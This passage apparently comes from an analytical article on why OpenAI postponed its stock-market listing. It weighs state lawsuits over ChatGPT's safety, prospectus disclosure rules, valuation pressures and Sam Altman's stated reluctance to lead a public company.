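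If OpenAI listed in the spring of 2027, investors would see all of its losses for 2026. A company going public can generally use its September accounts until about mid-February, after which it needs audited figures for the full year. The extra time will help only if revenue starts growing quickly again.

Lawsuits by US states could make the new date harder to meet. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

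Nearly all of these suits came too late to explain the delay, since Altman had ruled out 2026 a month before the eight states sued. A pending lawsuit also does not legally stop a company from listing. The company must describe any material suits in its prospectus, and investors then decide how much less to pay for the shares. Facebook, for example, went public in May 2012 while Yahoo was suing it over patents.

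The financial impact of the state suits is harder to estimate than that of a patent dispute, because a state can ask a court to order changes to a product as well as penalties. If OpenAI wanted to reduce the Foundation's rights before the IPO, it would also have to notify California, which is now suing it. Cases like these often take years, so a delay of a few months would not outlast them. OpenAI will probably have to settle them or list while they are pending.

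Price and readiness together explain the delay better than safety does. OpenAI's losses and the weak market for technology shares made a $1 trillion valuation hard to get in 2026, and Altman would not take less. His finance chief also did not think the company was ready. Safety concerns probably made the decision easier to defend in September, and may have removed any remaining chance of a 2026 listing.

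### How much Altman's reluctance matters

According to reports from the spring, Altman wanted OpenAI to list by the end of 2026, even though he expected to dislike running a public company, as his "0%" remark suggested. Friar, who had praised the public markets, reportedly thought that was too soon.

Rogelberg pointed out the same tension in June, in a headline that contrasted the "0%" remark with OpenAI's steps towards an IPO. The two are consistent, since Altman had said in the same podcast that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital, and a chief executive can want to raise money without wanting to run a public company.

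His reluctance may have made it easier for him to wait. Someone eager to run a public company might have accepted the advisers' offer of an earlier listing at a lower price. OpenAI's remark in June that some plans were easier for a private company also sounds like Altman, who had called being private "wonderful" six months earlier. But none of the reports on the delay say that he postponed the IPO to avoid running a public company, and if that had been his priority, he would hardly have pressed for a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026.
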